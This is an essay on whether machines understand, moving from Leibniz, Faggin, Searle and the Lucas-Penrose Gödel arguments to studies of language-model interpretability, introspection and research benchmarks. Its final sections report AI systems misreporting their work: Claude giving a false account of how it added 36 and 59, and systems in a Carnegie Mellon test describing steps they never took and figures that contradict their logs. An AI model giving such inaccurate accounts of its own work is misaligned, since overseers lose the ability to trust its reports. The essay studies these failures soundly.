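It may still seem that a machine can't understand anything if its makers can account for everything it does. In *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until they could walk into it as they would into a mill. Inside, they would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to a substance without parts, not to a machine.

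Philosophers disagree about how Leibniz's mill argument is supposed to work. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, notes that some readers think it is about what mechanisms can explain, while others think it is about the unity of a conscious subject. Lodge (2014) examined three earlier interpretations before proposing a new one.

If Leibniz's point is only that visitors wouldn't see any perceptions, it doesn't show that there are none. *Introduction: The mind as computer* replies that looking at a brain gives us information in the wrong vocabulary, about synapses rather than thoughts. Similarly, a 6502 processor can add, but visitors to an enlarged one would see only switches turning on and off.

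A defender of Leibniz could answer that an engineer can show the visitors how the switches carry out addition, while nobody can show them how a mechanism produces the experience of smelling a rose. This is a serious point about experience, but it is weaker against the idea that a machine can understand why its answers are right, if such understanding is a set of abilities. The engineer could also show the visitors how the deriving adder works out its method for base seven.

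### Faggin on consciousness and comprehension

Federico Faggin, who led the design of the Intel 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, argues in *Irreducible* (2024) that computers understand nothing. The hardware has to distinguish a 0 from a 1, but only the programmer knows what either of them means. He writes that a program that receives no outside data is completely predictable to anyone who knows all the details. That claim is too strong if it includes predicting whether a program will ever stop, as the machine Antihydra shows. Faggin thinks the intelligence people see in machines belongs to the programmers, who turned their own comprehension into algorithms.

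This describes the carrying adder well, but not the addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, because no programmer gave that network its method. Faggin points out that people still design the program that learns, but that doesn't make the method it learns theirs, just as a greyhound's speed doesn't belong to the breeder who arranged the matings.

Faggin also has a more interesting argument, that computers aren't conscious because we can know them completely. Anyone can copy a computer's bits, so any number of observers can know its whole internal state, but only the person having a conscious experience can know it from the inside. With the physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano, he proposes that consciousness is a kind of quantum state that nobody can copy.

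But if a computer had experiences, people could copy all its bits without finding out what those experiences were like. Similarly, if somebody could defy the laws of physics and make a perfect duplicate of a woman with a headache, the duplicate might have a headache too, but onlookers wouldn't feel either one.

For Faggin, comprehension means getting the meaning out of qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the scent of a rose. By that definition, something without experiences can't comprehend, whatever it can do, so whether computers comprehend depends on whether they are conscious. Faggin (2018) wrote in *From Silicon Gate to Microprocessors to AI to Consciousness* that whenever he says something is or isn't conscious, he is making "an unprovable attribution", which must include his claim that computers are not conscious.

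He does offer some evidence from what machines can do. A neural network needs many pictures of cups to recognise one, while a child who sees her mother pour milk into a cup may realise at once what cups are for. He also says comprehension is not algorithmic, as John Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued from Gödel's theorem. In 2018 he said that a robot could never achieve the truly creative parts of human intelligence. If we judge creativity by its results, the mathematics of autumn 2026 counts against him, including the shorter proof about swapping dancers, which used two new ideas. He could answer that no experience of insight accompanied those ideas, but his claim would then no longer depend on what machines can do.

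### Explaining a process at more than one level

Searle came close to the same inference when he discussed a robot that behaves exactly like a person. He agreed that we would naturally credit it with a mind. But he wrote that we would stop, and regard it as an ingenious dummy, if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

Explaining a process at one level doesn't make what is true of it at another level any less true. Searle himself pointed out in The New York Review of Books that the behaviour of molecules explains why a table is solid, but the table is still solid. Robinson (2025) makes a similar point in *Irreducible by Federico Faggin*, a hostile review of Faggin's book. Quantum physics gives a very strange account of what a hammer is made of, but a hammer still pounds nails. Likewise, if neuroscientists could one day account for every nerve cell that fires while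 a mathematician follows a proof, they would not have shown that she didn't understand it.

Searle accepts this about brains, since he thinks that processes in nerve cells cause consciousness, which is a feature of the brain. He treats the robot differently because he believes that a program can't have the necessary causal powers. If he is right, the robot doesn't understand because its program lacks those powers, not because somebody can explain how the robot works.

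Learning how a system works can still be a good reason to stop crediting it with understanding. If we find out that Block's machine takes its replies from a list, we should withdraw the credit, as a teacher would if she found the answers written on a pupil's sleeve. The makers of the deriving adder would know just as much about their machine, but they would know that its method for base seven came from the reason carrying works.

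## Does Gödel's theorem show that understanding is more than following rules?

The deriving adder works out its method from definitions and laws that its programmers gave it, and it can't prove anything that doesn't follow from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent set of rules covering simple arithmetic leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. Several people have concluded that human understanding goes beyond any set of rules, because we can apparently see that some of these unproved statements are true.

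### The sentence a system cannot prove

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving other statements from them. The rules apply only to the form of the statements, so a program can check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

Gödel gave every statement and proof a code number. Checking whether a series of lines proves a statement then means checking a relation between two numbers, much like checking whether one number divides another. A system with enough arithmetic can therefore prove things about its own proofs. Gödel used this to construct a sentence, G, which is about whole numbers but amounts to "this system has no proof of G".

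1. Suppose that the system proves G.
2. That proof has a code number, and the system can confirm by calculation that the number belongs to a proof of G. So it also proves that G has a proof, which is the opposite of G.
3. The system is then inconsistent.
4. So a consistent system never proves G. But G means exactly that, so G is true.

This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and his second follows from it. The reasoning in these four steps can itself be carried out in arithmetic, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out for a consistent system. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency.

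### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of a mind.

1. Machines are definite. A machine has a limited number of parts, so it has a limited number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions.
2. Someone could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of that formal system.
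3. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that it can't produce as true.
4. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. So we can do something that the machine can't, and we are not that machine.

Since this works for any machine that anyone cares to specify, Lucas concluded that we are not machines at all.

A programmer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms. Lucas answered that she would then have a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence of its own. Even if she made the machine add Gödel sentences automatically without end, it would still be following a definite rule, so it would have another Gödel sentence outside that endless series. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who outdoes a machine in this way has beaten only that one, not all machines at once. Lucas agreed, but he was trying to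 prove only that a mind is different from each machine, not that minds are better than machines.

If the programmer keeps improving her machine, the contest continues through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. No algorithm can name all of them. In *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk from 1996, Lucas said that people who run out of names will invent new ones by ingenuity, not by rule. He was confident of this but lacked the proof his critics wanted.

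### Penrose on understanding

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using the halting theorem and considering all the world's mathematicians together. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he offered a new version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
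2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F.
3. A sound system is consistent, so I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ can't prove this sentence, although on our assumption F′ can prove whatever I can.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my powers of reasoning.

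Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding is not computation. His claim is bolder than Searle's, who accepted that a computer might answer as well as a Chinese speaker while understanding nothing. For Penrose, understanding affects which answers one can reach, so a computer without it must miss some that a person can reach. He thought understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate, perhaps on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside nerve cells. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness than why computations should.

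### The missing premise

Hilary Putnam objected to Lucas that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. To outdo the machine, Lucas has to know that it is consistent. As the mathematician Good (1967) put it in *Human and Machine Logic*, a person will believe G if he believes that the system is consistent.

We know, or very nearly know, that some systems are consistent. The standard axioms of arithmetic include statements such as *x* + 0 = *x*. Anyone who knows what the symbols stand for can see that the axioms are true and that the rules lead from truths only to truths, so the system will never prove a contradiction. Gerhard Gentzen also rigorously proved its consistency in 1936, using a principle from outside the system. A person who understands what the axioms are about can therefore reach a conclusion that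 someone who only applies the rules can't. This is good support for Lucas's argument, but a second machine can have Gentzen's principle among its axioms and prove the first machine's Gödel sentence, just as people do.

The machine that supposedly represents a human mind would be far more complicated, and nobody could see at a glance that it is consistent. In *Satan stultified* (1968), Lucas replied that he can instead ask the mechanist, who claims that Lucas is this machine, whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent, and so a hopeless model of a mind. If he says no, the machine must be consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, and Lucas then knows that the sentence is true.

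However, Lucas has now received a hint. If the mechanist gave the machine the same hint, it could prove G in one step. Lucas would say that a machine with an extra premise is a different machine, while a conscious being can learn something about itself and remain the same being. But a person who has been told something can also prove things she couldn't prove before. If learning a fact makes the machine a different machine, Lucas needs to explain why the same isn't true of him, and he gives no reason that doesn't already assume he isn't a machine.

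*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that a machine can prove more about its own consistency than Lucas and Penrose thought. According to the paper, the sentence Gödel used to express consistency demands more than consistency requires. Consistency requires only that no actual derivation ends in a contradiction, and the paper argues that ordinary arithmetic can verify this about itself. The machine still can't prove G, so the one difference Lucas saw between minds and machines would remain.

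### Are people consistent?

Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so such a machine could prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that our inconsistencies are mistakes, which we withdraw when we notice them, and that we aren't willing to assert just any statement.

This shows that people try to be consistent, but not that they succeed. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, and nobody published a refutation until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine, all outstanding logicians, proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only what they find "unassailably true" counts. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that Penrose never made clear what that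 phrase means.

Correcting mistakes is also a problem for the second step of Lucas's argument. Suppose a machine accepts statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas said that one can find a Gödel sentence for this machine too, since it follows definite rules. But Gödel's theorem applies to statements that a machine could list, and there may be no way to list the statements this machine will never drop, because it might still drop any of them later. So a machine can follow definite rules even though the statements it never drops are not the theorems of any formal system.

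Penrose's premise that I know my reasoning is sound may also lead to a contradiction by itself. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Benacerraf derived a contradiction from a similar principle without mentioning machines. Take the sentence "I can't prove this sentence", and suppose I can prove that whatever I prove is true. If I could prove the sentence, it would be true, and so I couldn't prove it. Therefore I can't prove it. But that is what the sentence means, so I have just proved it. Chalmers raised much the same objection to Penrose's argument. If the premise is contradictory by itself, the contradiction at the end of Penrose's argument doesn't show that the assumption about F is false.

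### Ideal minds and ideal machines

No actual person could prove infinitely many theorems, and David Boyer pointed out that a machine could store everything one person ever says, since that list is finite. Lucas answered in his *Retrospect* (1990) that the question is what a living person *could* still do. This answer relies on idealization. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro, whom Fano and Graziani quote in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (2011), remarked that "things get interesting only when we idealize, but things also get murky." Lucas has to compare a machine that has unlimited memory with a person who never dies, and assume that this person's settled beliefs would be consistent.

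Somebody also has to work out the Gödel sentence of a machine as complicated as a brain. Lucas said other mathematicians and computers could help him. That deals with the labour, but the helpers would still have to know whether the machine is consistent. The logician Martin Davis was convinced that human brains can't escape incompleteness. But according to *Martin Davis* (2025), he thought Gödel's theorem had "nothing decisive to contribute" to the question of whether the mind is a computer.

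### Blueprints and self-knowledge

To use a machine's Gödel sentence against it, a person needs to know the machine's program and that the program is sound, or at least consistent. She needs the program because the sentence depends on it. Benacerraf pointed out that if someone gave Lucas the machine as a sealed box, he would have no reason to think he could discover its program by watching what it prints. Even a person with the complete blueprint may not know that the program is sound or consistent, because a blueprint lists the axioms and rules without indicating whether they are true.

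Benacerraf rebuilt Lucas's argument carefully to see what follows from it. He found that three claims about a machine can't all be true:

- I can prove that the machine is capable of simple arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything it proves is something I can prove.
- It can prove everything that I can.

Lucas gives up the third claim, but Benacerraf pointed out that one could equally well give up the second. I may be a machine whose program is so complicated that I can't find out which machine I am. Benacerraf joked that if he is a machine, his nature bars him from obeying the ancient command to know thyself. I also couldn't recognise a copy of myself, at least not by proving from its program that it meets all three conditions.

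Logicians have since made this limit more exact, using idealised machines that "know" statements of arithmetic. Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, explains that a truthful machine of this kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) points out that it can know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, without knowing which, or it can know exactly which machine it is, without knowing that it is truthful.

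Gödel had reached a similar view in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951, published only in 1995. He said that some finite rule might produce all the mathematics that people can ever prove. If so, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct, though we might have good empirical evidence. The mind would then be a finite machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning". He thought his theorems established only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that people can never solve, or both. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines and that no such problems exist, but he knew that his theorems didn't prove this.

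Lucas thought Benacerraf had saved mechanism only by depriving it of content. He argued that the claim that a person is a machine is uninformative if nobody will say which machine, and that mechanism is worrying only if the person's program could be known. But a claim can be informative without identifying a particular person or thing. If my coat disappears at a party, I may know that one of the thirty guests took it without knowing which. Lucas also said that he could rule out each machine in turn, which would be like clearing every guest. But he can rule out a machine only if he knows that it is consistent, or is told so by someone who knows.

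These limits apply to what a machine can prove about itself, not necessarily to what its makers can know about it. If a machine proves only theorems of ordinary arithmetic, Gödel's theorem doesn't stop its makers from understanding it, and they can know that it is consistent. But suppose they built a machine that could prove everything they could ever prove. If they could prove from its program that it was consistent, the machine could prove this too, and by Gödel's second theorem it would then be inconsistent. So they could never prove that such a machine was consistent, even with its complete blueprint and unlimited time. They could still trust it because of its record, and prove many other things about it.

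### A machine with a mind of its own

Near the end of his 1961 paper, Lucas discussed Turing's suggestion that brains and machines might resemble a nuclear pile, which does very little below a critical size and a great deal above it. Lucas granted that a machine might become so complicated that nobody could predict it, even in principle, and that it "might begin to have a mind of its own". It would do intelligent things that its programmers had never planned. He wrote that it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". Its builders would have created a mind, as parents do, but by wiring up valves and relays.

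His 1990 retrospect doesn't repeat this, but it describes mechanism as the claim that the workings of the mind "can be entirely understood" in terms of a definite finite system. In 1996 he recalled accepting that we might one day create something made of silicon that had a mind of its own.

Lucas can seem to use "machine" to mean something its makers can understand. If so, the claim that makers fully understand their machines would be true by definition, and useless, because we would have to find out whether the makers of a chess program understood it before we could call it a machine.

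His 1961 definition of a machine is more careful than that. It requires that we can understand the whole in terms of its parts, and that each part's operation is either fixed by its construction and starting state or a random choice between definite options. If "understand" means only "work out in principle", a trained neural network meets this definition, because anyone with the weights and enough time could calculate its outputs. It would count as a machine even if its makers could explain very little about it.

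But on this reading, complexity alone could never turn a machine into a mind, because if every valve and relay follows a definite rule, a billion of them together do too. Lucas would need parts that follow no such rule, but in 1996 he quoted a commentator who said that no known physical process could be used to build a device more powerful than a Turing machine. Penrose saw that he needed new physics and tried to find it.

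Lucas also wrote that nobody could tell the limits of what his new kind of artefact could do just from knowing how its builders put it together. That is already true of Antihydra, the six-state machine whose rules fit on one line. Nobody has been able to tell from those rules whether it will ever stop, but this is no reason to think it has a mind.

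## Do language models know why their own answers are right?

Gödel's theorem concerns ideal machines that prove theorems forever. Language models answer ordinary questions, and people can ask them for their reasons. Researchers can compare the reason a model gives with the computation that produced its answer, and test whether the model can use that reason on a new problem.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

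In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds two-digit numbers, using attribution graphs as they did for Claude's rhymes. For 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel paths.

One path estimated the answer. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path worked out only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and Claude answered 95.

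The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so Claude had not used the method it described.

Lindsey and colleagues think this happened because Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating its training text, where people describe carrying. It developed the two paths because they helped it predict the right number, and nobody had written a description of them that it could imitate.

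This evidence comes from one sum and one old model, and an attribution graph is a simplified picture of what a model does. However, the researchers also found the last-digit feature active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number is the number of years since 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

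### A good reason that was not the cause

Claude's reply was a false answer to "How did you get 95?", which is about what happened inside Claude, but it would have been a good answer to "Why is 95 right?", a question about arithmetic. People give this kind of answer too. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a picture and then prove it without mentioning the picture, and nobody concludes from this that she doesn't understand the theorem.

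So the experiment shows that Claude described its own computation wrongly, but not that it didn't know why 95 is right. To find out, we would have to test whether it could use the idea of carrying in other sums, such as adding columns of days, hours and minutes, as with the deriving adder.

Anyone who believed Claude's description would still be misled about when to trust its sums. The method it actually used works if its estimate is less than 5 away from the true answer. If it had estimated 36 + 59 as 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and Claude would have been wrong by ten. A person who carries correctly never makes that mistake. To learn why Claude's sums are usually right, an engineer would have to find out how accurate its estimates are, and Claude's description of carrying would give her no reason to check.

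In other cases, the reason a model gives matches what happened inside it. Lindsey and colleagues told the same model about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested disturbed vision, and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect sight. The researchers found that features for preeclampsia had been active before the model answered, although the word was not in the question. When they suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead. The reason the model gave was therefore at least part of what caused its answer.

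Both results are consistent with the training-text explanation. Doctors write down how they get from symptoms to a diagnosis, so a model that learns from their writing may learn a similar method along with the words that describe it. Hardly anyone writes that they added two numbers by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately.

### People also misreport their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct knowledge of what causes their judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly preferred those on the right.

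| Position in the row | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Far left | 12% |
| Second | 17% |
| Third | 31% |
| Far right | 40% |

None of the shoppers mentioned position when Nisbett and Wilson asked for their reasons. Asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, and some gave the interviewer a worried look. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this situation don't observe the cause of their choice. They give a reason that sounds plausible in their culture, and a stranger guessing might well have given the same one.

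The shoppers' explanations are much like Claude's account of carrying, as Lindsey and colleagues describe it. If a false account of one's own thinking proved a lack of understanding, people would understand very little. Claude's account is better in one way, because carrying does show that the answer is 95. The shoppers couldn't have had a good reason for thinking one pair better than another, since the pairs were the same.

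### Can a model report a thought that somebody planted?

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they are thinking, even if they don't know what caused it. Jack Lindsey, who led the study of the 36 + 59 sum, has tested whether models know anything about what they are thinking. A model that says it is thinking about the sea may only be producing a likely sentence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore planted the thought himself, so that he knew what a true report would be.

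He took the pattern of activity that represents a concept in the model and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers might have planted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. VentureBeat reports that after he planted "betrayal", Claude replied that it was experiencing something like an intrusive thought about betrayal.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but even they usually failed. Knowledge Atlas' *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a success rate of about 20 per cent for Opus 4.1 with the pattern at the best strength and in the best layer. This is still far better than chance, since a model that guessed would have had to pick the right word out of thousands. In another test, Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking of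 an unrelated word. The activity for the word was stronger when he had told them to think of it.

In a test that bears more directly on reasons, Lindsey put a word that didn't belong into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Models tended to say it was an accident. But if he had also planted the word's concept in their earlier activity, they were more likely to accept the word as their own. They were apparently checking the word against a record of what they had been about to write, not just judging whether it suited the sentence. They were also easy to fool, because tampering with that record could make them claim a word they had never chosen.

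Macar, Yang and colleagues later found, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, that models noticed planted concepts moderately often and never reported one when there was none. Models did this best when playing the assistant, the role companies train them for after they have learned to predict text. The researchers concluded that most of the ability comes from that later training.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large models whose weights are public. These models often detected that something was odd but could not identify it, and then tended to name a common, concrete thing such as an apple. This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson thought the shoppers did, since the models filled in what they could not identify with a plausible guess.

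A planted concept is also much simpler to report than a method. To describe how it added 36 and 59, Claude would have had to report that it was running two paths and how it combined them. None of these experiments tested for such a complicated report, and a model that misses four out of five planted words is unlikely to produce one.

### Defining a concept and then using it

A model might understand a subject very well without understanding its own workings. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested models' understanding of concepts by asking them to define a concept and then use it.

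In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When they gave it an ABAB poem with a missing word, it filled in one that didn't rhyme. They asked it whether the word rhymed, and it answered no. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

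Their argument starts from how exams work. An exam covers only a few of the possible questions about a subject, but this is enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write haiku with the same fault. If someone gives the right definition, we can be fairly sure that their haiku will be right too. We can draw the same conclusion about a model only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

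The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they made mistakes with a concept after defining it correctly.

| Task | Wrong, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% | 33% |
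| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 29% | 52% |

(For the first task, Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of 0.55 instead of 28 per cent. They doubled the error rate so that a model that guessed would score 1.)

They also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was inconsistent less than 2 per cent.

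The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts, so nobody knows how often they would have failed. Students often memorise definitions they can't use, which is why teachers set problems. In one supplementary analysis, models had to answer some questions about examples correctly as well as give the definition. This only slightly improved their record on further questions, which supports the researchers' argument. Some of the marking was also open to dispute. The examples of psychological biases were posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts can reasonably disagree about which bias a post shows.

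The error rates are too old to be evidence about current models. But the experiment shows that a correct definition by itself is poor evidence of understanding, whether a person or a model gives it. This agrees with Hills, who holds that people who understand something must be able to apply their own explanation of it to similar cases.

### Grades of understanding

Another approach is to look at the mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding and link each to something researchers can find inside a model.

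Conceptual understanding is the lowest level of understanding. A model has it if one feature connects the many different ways a thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. The feature must also respond most strongly to that bridge, rather than to bridges in general, and affect what the model writes. Researchers have tested both conditions.

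The next grade is understanding the state of the world, which requires links between features that match facts, such as a link between Michael Jordan and basketball. The highest grade is principled understanding, which a model reaches when it stops relying on separate memorised facts and learns a compact circuit that connects them. An example is the small network that learned to add by combining angles on circles.

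Beckmann and Queloz don't think a language model as a whole belongs to one grade. The same model can recite a sentence from memory, answer one question with a crude rule of thumb, and answer another with a real principle. It may also use several of these for a single answer. They would therefore ask which mechanism does a particular job. When Claude did addition, it took the last digit from a memorised table of one-digit sums, but it used the table flexibly, including to help date journal volumes.

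This is more informative than asking whether AI "really" understands, and it takes account of Block's point that what goes on inside a system matters. But their highest grade is lower than it sounds. The addition network has a principle that covers all its sums, yet it can't explain the principle or adapt it to a different modulus. It is closer to the carrying adder, which uses a good method without having the reason for it, than to the deriving adder.

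Other writers think that models trained on text have no understanding. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody can learn what words mean from text alone. They imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and reply in place of one of them. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

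The Golden Gate Bridge feature is evidence against the simplest form of this view, in which a model only counts which words tend to follow which. It doesn't address the deeper claim, close to Searle's, that symbols get their meaning from something outside the text. But Bender and Koller also use their story to predict that such a system will fail when it meets a problem unlike anything in its text. Advice about bears is no longer a good test because people have written so much of it. A better test would use problems whose answers nobody has published.

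### New problems in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less. With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than three dollars per problem. Without the web it got 46 right, and it wrongly rejected two problems as impossible.

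Most of the problems were variations on published work. One concerns a kind of black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to see which equations depend on the number of dimensions, change them, and solve the new ones by computer. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker systems, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is the same kind of mistake the carrying adder makes when it carries at ten in base seven. Astra changed the equations correctly.

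Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. After the experts corrected these, their answers agreed with Astra's. Astra's answers therefore led people to find the errors, though the paper doesn't say that Astra pointed them out.

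The test graded only the final answers, so it does not show directly that Astra could have explained them. It is still strong evidence that Astra took account of why its formulas hold, because the answers were numbers that nobody could guess, and a system that ignored those reasons would have gone wrong whenever a condition changed, as the weaker systems did. In mathematics, models have written out their reasons in proofs that a computer then checked.

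Chandra and colleagues say that the problems needed known techniques and no great originality. They also found that current systems are not good at dropping a problem that proves too hard and choosing a simpler one that is still interesting. When asked to suggest new problems, the systems focused on details that a physicist might find dull. These are impressions from working with the systems, and Chandra and colleagues had no way to measure them.

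### Knowing when an answer is good enough

In real research, nobody supplies a problem with a definite answer, and researchers have to judge for themselves whether their work is right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

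Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

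That last weakness is the most relevant, because someone who knows why an answer is good should be able to see when another one is better. The models' preference might only be a bias towards a familiar style, which people also have. But a researcher who can't rank her own work against a colleague's has a poor grasp of what makes it right, even if each calculation is correct.

In a test at Carnegie Mellon University, AI systems showed a more basic fault by misreporting their own work. Inc. Russia reports that researchers there gave nine systems 15 open scientific problems each, with powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions of the scientists who had set the problems. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, in most cases because the system described steps it had not carried out. Some papers also gave figures that did not match the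 system's own log. Astra did best, with no such violations in 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine systems had at least one in every paper.

When Claude explained its addition, it also described steps it hadn't taken, but it had no record of that computation to consult. The systems in this test could have checked their papers against logs of what they had done. The number of failures is uncertain because Astra itself was the judge, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.
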